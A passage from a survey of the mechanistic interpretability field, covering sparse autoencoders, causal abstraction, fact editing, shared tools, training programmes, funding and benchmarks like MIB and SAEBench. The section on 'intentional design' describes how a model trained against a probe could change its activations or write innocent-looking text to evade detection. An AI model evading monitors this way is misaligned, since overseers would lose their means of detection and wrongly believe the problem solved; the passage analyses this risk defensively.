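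They began with artificial data made from known shapes, including spheres and Möbius strips. An autoencoder with 512 features captured the shapes best when it used about four features at a time. With fewer, it broke a shape into fragments, a failure they call shattering. With far more, it spread each shape over many partly overlapping features, which they call dilution. Autoencoders trained on real language models showed dilution.

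Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one feature labelled as cold weather and another labelled as extreme heat. Each label is right about part of the temperature curve, but neither reveals that the model has a temperature scale. The labels were even less informative for a set of words that the model had arranged by how closely they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder spread this arrangement over 23 features, whose labels included words beginning with "Hor", names beginning with "Mor", and the names of parties in legal opinions. A person reading these labels one at a time would not guess that the model was sorting words by sound.

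Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved concepts explain several known problems with sparse autoencoders. Other researchers had found that training the same autoencoder twice often produces different features. If the underlying concept is a curve, there may be many equally good ways to cover it with straight directions, and each training run may find a different one. Steering with one feature may fail because it pushes the activations off the curve. They show that curved concepts could cause these problems, but not how much of the trouble they cause. Some concepts may be straight directions, and their features could be unstable for other reasons.

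The researchers don't recommend giving up sparse autoencoders. They developed a procedure that looks for groups of features that tend to fire together, or tend not to, and then examines the shape each group forms. It found known and new shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They consider it a stopgap, because features that belong to several shapes make the groups unreliable.

### Can a shape be used to train a model?

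In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model by correcting the shape of its representations, without giving it any right answers. Seven of the paper's 15 authors, including David Bau of Northeastern University, list a university affiliation.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier research from the same programme had found that the model adds the numbers 6 and 4 using circles. On a circle with period T, the number v sits at the point

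(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

so on the circle with period 10, the numbers 3 and 13 share a point, just as they share a last digit. The model uses several such circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. It therefore adds the months as ordinary decimal numbers, even though the year has a cycle of 12. Its points don't lie exactly where they should, and it makes mistakes when the total goes above 12. Across all 1,074 questions it got 36.3% right.

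Todd and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model's weights to move the points closer to their ideal positions. They trained it only on questions with totals up to 24, but tested the model on totals up to 96. The model's score rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, which uses the right answers. On a second task, starting a new line at the right width, the average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6.

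This is unusually good evidence that the circles matter, because the researchers predicted that correcting them would improve the answers, and it did. But the circles don't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers copied just the corrected circles into the original model, its score rose only to 37.3%, so training must have changed something else as well. Copying the 16 directions in which the activations had changed most recovered most of the improvement.

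### How does Goodfire study models it did not train?

Most of this research uses models that other organisations trained. Goodfire runs open-weight models on its own machines, which gives it access to all the activations. In January 2025 Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for two Llama models, the larger with 70 billion parameters, so that others could study them too.

In February 2026 it described the infrastructure it used to collect activations from a trillion-parameter open-weight model. In the interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, two of its employees discuss steering a model of that size in real time. Such a model has about 15,000 times as many parameters as the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Model size therefore no longer prevents recording activations or steering, but a company can do both without being able to explain how the model works.

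Open weights usually come without the training data, so Goodfire often can't trace an odd behaviour to its source the way a large laboratory can. This is one reason to train a small model from scratch, as Bushnaq and colleagues did.

Specialised companies also gain access to scientific models through partners. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a research organisation, on Evo 2, the institute's model of DNA. It also found that a model from Prima Mente, an early customer, relied mainly on the length of DNA fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. With such models, researchers can ask whether a network has learned something about nature that scientists don't know, a question that rarely comes up with chatbots. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* presents this kind of discovery as one of the company's two main lines of business.

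Customers also impose conditions that academic researchers can often avoid. If a customer can't share sensitive data, Goodfire has to develop a method on synthetic examples and hope it works on real ones. If the customer's users write in several languages, a probe has to work in all of them. These conditions can expose weaknesses that a simpler experiment would miss.

Customers' influence on the fundamental programmes is harder to see. Sharkey began work on parameter decomposition before joining Goodfire, and no product depends on it yet. Goodfire has promised to keep investing in basic research, but it did so in a funding announcement. The clearest link between the basic research and the business is the company's other main line of work, which it calls intentional design.

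### What is intentional design?

Intentional design means using interpretability to control what a model learns during training. McGrath made the case for it in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026). He argues that developers currently train models by trial and error, choosing data, testing the result and adjusting without seeing what the model learns from any particular example.

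McGrath gives the example of a set of maths solutions written in the style of a pirate. A model trained on them gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's researchers used sparse autoencoder features to estimate what a single training step would change. The predicted changes involved maths and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and a habit of starting sentences with "So". McGrath wants developers to be able to choose among such changes, so that the model could learn the maths without the pirate speech.

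McGrath says that deleting the pirate directions from each training update fails because the model finds another way to represent pirate speech. Other algorithms can do it, he says, but current techniques work mainly on fairly simple behaviours. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project by one of the researchers from the weights project, tries fine-tuning the 67-million-parameter model one piece at a time, partly to check that the pieces are real.

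The main worry about intentional design is that a model may learn to evade the detector. Suppose developers train a probe to recognise when a model is making something up, and then train the model to lower the probe's score. The model could do this by making fewer things up, or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer detects when it makes things up. The second outcome is worse than not using the probe, because the developers would lose their means of detecting the problem and might believe they had solved it.

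McGrath accepts that simple versions of the method fail in this way. To avoid this, Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model as it processes the text the original model has written, and uses the probe's score as the reward. The model being trained can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, because the probe doesn't measure its activations. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

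This answers the simplest form of the worry well. But the model might still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy doesn't recognise as false. Hallucinations are also a relatively easy test. A model that hides its intentions could write innocent text, and a copy that sees only the text would have little evidence of them.

Todd and colleagues trained a model directly on readings from its own activations, which is the risky arrangement, and its answers improved. However, they were strengthening something the model already did, so training did not favour satisfying the reading in some other way. This is an easier test than removing a behaviour that the rest of training rewards.

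A second objection applies even if the training works. Amodei has proposed using interpretability to test models after training. If developers have already used the same tools in training, the test is no longer independent. McGrath suggests using faster tools such as sparse autoencoders for training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for the final test. He admits that this solution is hypothetical and that many current tools share the same assumptions about how networks represent things, so a model that learned to evade one of them might evade the others too.

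### Do other companies take a different approach?

Guide Labs builds models that are meant to be interpretable from the start, whereas Goodfire mostly explains models that already exist. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports how interpretability changes with model size and the amount of training data. The larger models learned human-understandable concepts more reliably and separated them more cleanly. More data brought the models' concepts closer to the ones people use.

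This would be an important finding if it held generally, because many researchers expect larger models to be harder to interpret. But Guide Labs designed its models to contain such concepts, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models become clearer as they grow. OpenAI's work on sparse networks, which are also readable by design, was less encouraging about the trade-offs, but it measured how small a circuit could be, while Guide Labs measured how clearly a model separates its concepts.

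Martian, another company in the field, is linked to university research through Barez, who led the 2026 survey and is also at Oxford. Goodfire has published much more than a survey or a single scaling study, covering both weights and activations. Guide Labs is still a useful comparison because it is testing whether building a readable network is easier than deciphering an ordinary one, a question Goodfire's main programmes mostly leave aside.

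## What do universities and non-profit groups add, and what do they depend on?

Universities have supplied much of the theory of what counts as an explanation of a network. Universities and non-profit groups also maintain many of the field's public tools and run many of its training programmes. Most of this work relies on models that companies chose to release, and the grants that fund it are small compared with what investors have put into Goodfire.

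### How can researchers test whether a network follows a procedure?

Causal abstraction tests whether a network reaches its answer by particular steps. A probe can show only that the network contains some information, and deleting a part can show only that the part matters. To run the test, researchers write down a simple procedure, pair each of its steps with a place in the network, and check whether changing a step has the same effect on the answer as changing the paired place.

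*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. A person might first add x and y to get an intermediate value S, then add z to get the answer. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and holds S at some location L, which could be a group of neurons.

The test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The researchers run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activations at L. They then run it on 1, 2 and 3, replace the activations at L with the recorded ones, and let the network finish. In the simple procedure, the same swap raises S from 3 to 9, so the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If, as hypothesised, the network stores x + y at L and uses it later, it should also answer 12 instead of the correct 6.

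A single swap can mislead. Each digit in 4, 5, 6 is three more than its counterpart in 1, 2, 3, so a location that held y + z would also produce 12. Recording L on 4, 6 and 9 instead separates the two possibilities:

| What the network stores at L | Answer for 1, 2, 3 with L from 4, 5, 6 | Answer for 1, 2, 3 with L from 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
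| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that it uses later | 6 | 6 |

The definition therefore requires a match for every pair of inputs a and a′:

procedure(a, with S taken from a′) = network(a, with L taken from a′)

Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, and so a million pairs of inputs. If the equation holds for all of them, and a similar test succeeds for the place that carries z, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. The procedure may leave out thousands of the network's connections, as long as each change to a step in the procedure has a counterpart in the network with the same result.

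Researchers learn more from this than from a probe. L might also contain traces of z, which a probe could find. But if the swapped network always adds the z from its original input, it does not use those traces.

Geiger and colleagues then studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not", as in "every baker eats no bread". A model based on BERT got 88% of the hardest test set right, and an older type of network, which reads text in order, got 46%. An algorithm can solve every case by comparing matching phrases in the two sentences and combining the results. Using interchange interventions, the researchers found that the BERT model partly followed this algorithm, but they found no sign of it in the older network.

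Outside toy examples, a network usually matches a proposed procedure only partly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses this score to measure how closely a procedure approximates a network.

A network may also spread S over many neurons that carry other information, so swapping whole neurons would swap that information too. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extends the definition to such cases. The researchers learn a rotation of the activations that gathers S into a few coordinates, swap only those, and rotate back.

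The rotation gives researchers more freedom to find a match, but too much freedom makes the test worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues, who work at Swiss universities, proved that under mild assumptions researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use curved transformations as well as rotations. They got perfect scores from language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Language researchers had found the same fault in probes years earlier. A high score is therefore informative only if researchers restrict the transformations they allow and can justify the restriction.

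### Does editing a fact show where the network stores it?

The 2022 ROME paper, by four university researchers, is better known than causal abstraction because it offered a practical method for editing facts in a model. Its tracing experiments suggested that the middle layers recall facts about a subject. The editing method treats the weights of one such layer as a lookup table, where the activations that represent "Space Needle" are a key and the layer's response is a value that carries facts about it.

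To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change the weights so that the key returns the new value:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, which helps protect other facts. Λ is the list of numbers that makes W′k equal v*. Like a piece in Goodfire's parameter decomposition, the correction measures the input along one direction and changes the output along another.

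The edits worked, and many readers took this to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that they could successfully edit facts in layers where tracing had detected little. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override a fact, but not that the fact was stored there. The correction was a joint effort by two researchers at Google and two at the University of North Carolina.

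Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists knowledge editing among the safety applications of interpretability, although the original argument for editing no longer holds.

### How does an experiment on a large open-weight model work?

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 810 gigabytes of memory, so it needs at least 11 high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few university groups have that many, or engineers who can split a model across them.

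This barrier has affected what researchers study. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open-weight models existed by the end of that period. Small models can still be the right choice for a fundamental question, but results from them may not hold for more capable ones.

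The group, based mainly at Northeastern University in Boston, built NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to narrow the gap. NNsight is a free software library for writing experiments. NDIF is a service that keeps large models loaded on shared machines and runs those experiments on them.

One of their examples uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher writes a few lines of code that set three neurons in one layer to 10, which makes the model produce a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". An ordinary library would run this code on the researcher's own machine, but with NNsight the researcher adds "remote=True", and nothing runs until the code is complete.

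NNsight then turns the code into an intervention graph, a list of what to read from the model, what to calculate and what to write back. The graph can't contain loops. For instance, a researcher can't set layer 5 to a value calculated from layer 10 in the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 5. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file. If the model is too big for one chip, every chip receives the whole graph and carries out its share. NDIF sends back only the values the researcher asked to save.

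Sending the experiment to the model is much more efficient than sending activations back and forth, as the earlier public system Petals does. It also lets many people share one copy of the model, because no graph changes the stored weights. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets researchers run any code, which makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate copy. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that, for models with 3 billion parameters or more, using NDIF was faster than running the experiment on a dedicated machine.

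However, NDIF can't give researchers access to the internals of a closed model. Its developers say that companies could offer this kind of access to models like Claude without revealing the parameters, and have encouraged them to do so. Even for open-weight models, a user needs permission from the model's provider. The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the government-funded machines to researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator. Others can run NNsight on their own hardware.

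NDIF has made large models available to people who had no access to any, but specialised companies can still work on larger and newer ones. The largest model that NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* advertised was still Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. By February 2026, Goodfire was collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

### Who runs and pays for the shared tools?

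The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern $9 million for NDIF, and the University of Illinois provides the computing cluster. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists a four-year agreement under which NSF had committed $6.2 million by October 2025. Some of the researchers also had grants from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

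TransformerLens is an older library for experiments on a researcher's own machine. Nanda wrote it in 2022, between leaving Anthropic and joining DeepMind, and took much of the design from Garçon. It converts different language models into one standard format, so the same code works on all of them. Because of this conversion, models take about three times longer to load than in rival libraries, but the delay hardly matters for the small models most people use it on. Joseph Bloom, a MATS alumnus, later maintained the library and then moved to the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*.

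Neuronpedia lets people look up features and steer models in a web browser. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and Decode Research operates it (Neuronpedia, *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, 2025). A MATS participant co-founded Decode Research in 2024. Lin released Neuronpedia's code and four terabytes of data, so the collection could survive if the organisation closed (Lin, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, 2025).

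Neuronpedia is independent of the large laboratories but has close ties to them. Its funders include Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and several smaller charities. In October 2026, seven of the nine releases featured on its front page came from Anthropic, participants in its fellowship programme, or Google DeepMind. The site listed 40 models, including 18 from Google, 12 from the Chinese company Alibaba and only three from non-profit groups.

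Those three belong to the Pythia and OLMo families, which are unusual because their developers released the training data as well as the parameters. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and saved 154 versions of each during training. Researchers can therefore see when a circuit appeared and whether it appeared at the same point in a larger model. Outside researchers can't do this with Llama or Gemma, because their developers published only the finished models.

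OLMo comes from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle. Ai2's tool OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that match a model's answer word for word. A match shows that the model was trained on the passage, but it might have given the same answer without it. Ai2 has far more money than most groups of its kind. In August 2025, NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2 to build open models, with about half coming from Nvidia. Even so, the larger of the two OLMo models on Neuronpedia has 32 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

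### What does MATS do?

MATS is the best-known training programme for this research. It matches newcomers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and some participants stay for another 6 to 12 months. Many mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and MATS has also recruited some from Goodfire. For the round that starts in January 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing and meals. A participant on a technical track can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, according to MATS's announcement.

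Nanda's group is one example of the arrangement. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked applicants in 2025 to spend about 12 hours on a research problem and write up what they had learned. About 32 would then do five weeks of online work, ending in a two-week project in pairs, and the best eight would go on to the full programme. Each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. Prior experience counts for little, and in one round five of the eight participants had hardly worked on interpretability before.

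The resulting papers are hard to assign to one kind of institution. BatchTopK, for example, is a widely used method for training sparse autoencoders. An earlier method, TopK, allows the same number of active features for every token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average, so the number can vary from token to token. Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, both newcomers, did most of the work at MATS, a non-profit group that housed and paid them. Nanda, the third author, leads a team at Google DeepMind and supervised them.

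Nanda, a laboratory employee, said in 2025 that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. MATS reports over 215 publications in four years, across all subjects. If both figures are right, he supervised about one in seven of the programme's publications.

The amount of interpretability research at MATS depends on what its organisers choose to support. For the winter 2025 round, they cut interpretability's share of places and gave more to testing and controlling models. MATS had little trouble finding mentors, as 87 people offered to take a total of 223 participants.

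### Grants, computing and staff

Nobody publishes a figure for total funding of interpretability research outside companies, and most of the large programmes cover AI safety or AI research as a whole. The sums below are therefore upper limits on what interpretability could receive, except for the Schmidt Sciences grants and NDIF's own award.

Philanthropy pays for much of the safety-related work. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety over five months (*A Call for AI Safety Research*, 2025). It also gave $12 million to the non-profit FAR.AI, which passes the money on to academics and independent researchers nominated by experts. *Grantmaking* lists the projects, including one at Berkeley on explaining the moves of superhuman game-playing systems. MATS received $2.3 million in March 2025 solely to extend the projects of one round, according to Good Ventures'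 *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses (2025)*. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences ran a call specifically for interpretability, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project (*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability*, 2026).

Government money goes mainly to computing. According to *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, on the funding website Granted AI, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has committed $35 million to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives US researchers free time on shared machines. Users must publish their results, so companies can't use it for secret work. One offer through the programme provides at least a month on four or more Nvidia servers, which normally contain eight chips each. That is enough to run the largest Llama model but not to train a comparable one.

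Some public funds include company money. Granted AI reports that the UK government's Alignment Project has about £27 million for research on keeping AI systems under control, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Goodfire raised nearly 17 times as much in its February 2026 funding round as NSF's whole award for NDIF.

Universities also lose people to companies. Seven of the researchers Nanda mentored at MATS now study interpretability at large laboratories, and two lead teams at the AI Security Institute. MATS says that 75% of those who took part before 2026 work in AI safety or security, but doesn't say how many joined companies. When *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* appeared in January 2025, both lead authors, Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, worked at Apollo Research. Sharkey has since moved to Goodfire and Chughtai to Google DeepMind.

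A few people move in the opposite direction, and some hold both kinds of post. David Bau, who leads NDIF, and Eric Todd, another member of the NDIF team, co-wrote Goodfire's 2026 paper on training a model by correcting the shape of its representations. Such arrangements let academics use a company's computers without giving up their jobs, but they also leave fewer researchers with no stake in a company's results.

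### Do universities lead companies or follow them?

The research on circles is the best recent example of universities supplying both ideas and people. In 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues at MIT showed that language models represent days of the week and months as circles. Goodfire's programme on curved shapes, including the 2026 experiment that improved a model's arithmetic with months, builds on findings like theirs. Two of the MIT researchers now work at large laboratories. Wes Gurnee led Anthropic's papers on curved shapes and on the workspace. Josh Engels joined Google DeepMind, where he and Nanda supervise MATS participants, according to Engels's posts.

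Causal abstraction also remains in use. *CAuSE* (2025) uses it to train a system that explains, in ordinary language, the decisions of classifiers that combine text and images. The training penalises the system whenever the same interchange intervention changes its output and the classifier's output in different ways. Geiger now works at Goodfire, though, so the company will get some of the credit for his future work.

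Universities can be criticised for often working on questions a company has already raised, but this work can still produce something new. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude plans its rhymes in advance. A paper at ICLR 2026 by Jim Maar, Denis Paperno and others proposed ways to measure such planning and applied them to rhymes. Neel Nanda was also an author, according to ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*. Circuit tracing also came from Anthropic, and a team at Fudan University in Shanghai has extended it. Anthropic's version takes the attention patterns as given, while the Fudan team set out to make attention interpretable as well.

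Mentors influence which questions newcomers choose. In the 2025 call for applicants, Nanda suggested a long list of problems and said he would be more excited by applications that matched his interests. He was pessimistic about explaining networks completely, months before he presented his team's new aims in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Someone who wanted to explain a network completely would have done better with another mentor. But he also asked applicants to surprise him, and said the ideal application would teach him something.

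The timing suggests that universities and non-profit groups don't simply follow the companies' decisions. MATS reduced its share of interpretability research almost a year before Google DeepMind announced its new approach. *Open Problems*, the field's shared research agenda, had lead authors from outside the large laboratories. When Schmidt Sciences offered money for interpretability in 2026, it asked for methods of detecting and reducing deception by AI models, the kind of measurable safety task that Nanda's team now favours.

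Funders may therefore shape the agenda as much as companies do, and the two groups overlap. Jake Mendel, who decides on grants for technical safety research at Coefficient Giving, used to be a scientist at Apollo Research and now mentors at MATS, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A student looking for a project, a mentor and a grant could easily get all three from people who have worked together. Language researchers at universities are more independent of this circle, since many of their questions about grammar and meaning are older than the large laboratories' interest in the subject. But they also need models to study, and companies make most of the capable ones.

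## Do benchmark results show who leads?

Benchmark results are better evidence about methods than about institutions. Researchers at universities and non-profit groups did most of the work on the three benchmarks discussed here, and a Stanford team took first place on one of them in September 2026. But several of the scores have serious faults, and the comparisons omit some of the best-known company methods.

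### Why is there no answer key?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing methods. To score a program that classifies photographs, researchers compare its answers with labels that people have written. An interpretability method produces an explanation of how a network works, but nobody has the correct explanation of a large model to compare it with. If two methods find different circuits for the same behaviour, researchers can't look up which is right, so they use substitutes for the correct explanation.

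Researchers can build a system whose workings they already know. In *SynthSAEBench*, for example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from known features to test whether sparse autoencoders would recover them. The features are straight directions by design, so an autoencoder that fails this test will probably fail on a real model too. Passing is weaker evidence that it will work on one, because real models may also use the curved shapes that Goodfire studies.

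Researchers can also run causal tests on a real model, in which they predict what will happen when they change part of it, then check. The result depends on what they change it to. If they substitute activations from a prompt with a different, random name, they learn how the model prefers the right name to a random one, but not how it produces the right name in general.

Researchers can also test whether a method helps with a practical task, such as steering a model or detecting a concept. Success is easy to judge, but a method can work without explaining how the model works.

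### How does MIB score a circuit?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is built mainly around causal tests. None of its 23 authors listed a company affiliation. The tasks are arithmetic, completing a sentence with the right name, and answering school science questions and multiple-choice questions about colours. The models are all open-weight and range from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Entrants upload their results, and the organisers score them on a private test set.

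One track of the benchmark tests how well methods find circuits. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should be completed with "Mary". Researchers leave the proposed circuit unchanged and replace the activations outside it with those from a prompt that has a different answer. If the circuit produces the answer, the model should still rank "Mary" above the other answer.

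They measure this preference with logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. Let m be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every part patched. Suppose the whole model favours "Mary" by 4 points and the fully patched model favours the other name by 4, so m(∅) is −4. If the circuit favours "Mary" by 2 points, its faithfulness is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. If it favours "Mary" by 8 points, its faithfulness is 1.5. A score above 1 is possible because some of the parts outside the circuit may normally hold the right answer back.

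A larger circuit usually recovers more of the behaviour, so Mueller and colleagues test each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. They then summarise the results in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Here k is the share of connections in the circuit, from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, and lower is better. The two can disagree about which method is best, as in this invented example:

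| Method | Faithfulness of smaller half of circuits | Faithfulness of larger half | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 |

Method A reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly at every size, yet method B has the higher CPR. Mueller and colleagues intended CPR for finding the parts that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including the effects of parts that hinder the task.

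### Who has the best circuits?

In the original comparison, a fast approximation to activation patching performed best on average. Exact patching requires a separate run for each connection, but the approximation estimates all the effects together using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small network to use a circuit they knew in advance. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked the circuit's real connections above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The best score was 0.81. Exact patching had one of the best CMD scores for GPT-2 on the names task, but it scored 0.28 on this test, worse than a random ranking. They had run it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the failure.

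Another possible reason is that exact patching tests one connection at a time. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead in GPT-2. Some attention heads supply the name in the sentence about Mary and John, and others act as backups that take over if the first group fails. When the researchers patched each group separately, the backups seemed more important, with an effect of 0.74 compared with 0.14 for the main heads, because patching the main heads triggered the backups. When they also stopped other parts of the model from compensating, the main heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60.

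Three teams entered the circuit track of a 2025 competition that used MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team got the strongest CPR scores by averaging several existing methods. Another did especially well on CMD by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. There was no clear winner, and some entrants tested only a few of the models.

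Two papers improved on these results in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that its method, RelP, had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two, compared with the methods in the original MIB paper. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reports a much bigger gain in CPR. All seven authors are at Stanford. Their method, MAttr, scores each part of the network. At each training step, it picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring parts alone and patches the rest, then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. The resulting single ranking yields a circuit of any size.

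MAttr clearly won by the benchmark's rules, averaging 5.6 on the official leaderboard against the runner-up's 1.95. But the score is odd for an explanation, because a circuit that behaves exactly like the model has a faithfulness of 1. An average of 5.6 means that MAttr's circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the model they are supposed to explain.

Arora and colleagues point out this flaw in CPR themselves. They add that large circuits dominate the score, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from the range between half the network and all of it alone. They propose another measure, which gives more weight to small circuits and tests only whether the right answer still ranks above the alternative. MAttr also does well on this measure.

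Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of MAttr's lead in CPR came from faithfulness above 1. On MIB's public test data, their own method had a better CMD than MAttr but a worse CPR. They are promoting a rival method, and they compared circuits made of whole components, while MAttr's leaderboard entry uses individual connections. But that entry's average of 5.6 requires faithfulness well above 1, so their criticism probably applies to it too. They also found that MAttr's circuits were more faithful than their own on MIB when they gave more weight to small circuits. Stanford therefore leads on CPR and has a strong method, but its lead in explaining what the models do is much less certain.

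### Can researchers find the variables a model uses?

MIB's other track tests whether researchers can find where a model stores a given quantity. In the sum 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a person carries a one, while in 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. If a set of features holds the carried digit, copying the values of those features from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

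The table gives average scores for Llama 3.1, as percentages, on three of the variables. The last row comes from the 2025 competition and shows the better of one team's two entries.

| What researchers swap | Answer to a multiple-choice question | Country of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the activations at one position | 77 | 47 | 35 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 80 | 50 | 38 |
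| Selected neurons | 86 | 53 | 47 |
| Directions learned for the purpose | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| 2025 competition entry | 95 | 70 | 53 |

Sparse autoencoders were designed to improve on neurons but did no better. The learned directions come from the rotation method that Geiger and others developed in 2023. This method has an advantage because it trains its directions on the same kind of swaps that the benchmark uses for scoring. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat it as a target for methods without that advantage.

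The competition entry added curved transformations to the rotation method. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may itself learn to compute the variable, even if the model doesn't use it, a problem Sutter and colleagues identified. The simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one, so extra flexibility doesn't seem to explain the gains. Neither the original methods nor the entry produced convincing evidence of a carried digit. Llama may add in some other way, perhaps with the circles that Goodfire's researchers have studied. If so, a low score is the correct result.

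### What does SAEBench measure?

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders with one another. The team built it through MATS with a grant from Open Philanthropy. Two independent researchers led the project, three other members worked at the non-profit Decode Research, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Neel Nanda supervised.

Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by how well it rebuilds activations from a small number of features. One such measure, loss recovered, replaces the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and checks how well it still predicts text:

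loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error with the activations rebuilt by the autoencoder, and H₀ is its error with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10, the autoencoder recovers (2.4 − 10) / (2.0 − 10) = 95% of the loss. However, a large enough dictionary could get a perfect score without explaining anything, by having a separate entry for every possible activation.

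Karvonen and colleagues therefore used eight tests. One of those colleagues, David Chanin, audited most of the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The last column of this table summarises the findings.

| Test | Question | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well? | Measures of reconstruction could tell similar autoencoders apart |
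| Sparse probing | Can one or a few features detect a named concept? | Best of the rest, in a newer version with 113 datasets |
| Absorption | Does a feature miss cases that a more specific feature has taken over? | Not audited |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model predict when a feature will activate from a description of it? | Repeatable, but can't separate similar autoencoders |
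| RAVEL | Can researchers change a city's country without changing its language? | One part useful, another noisy |
| Unlearning | Can researchers remove knowledge of biology and leave the rest? | Not audited |
| Spurious correlation removal | Can researchers stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender? | Should not be used |
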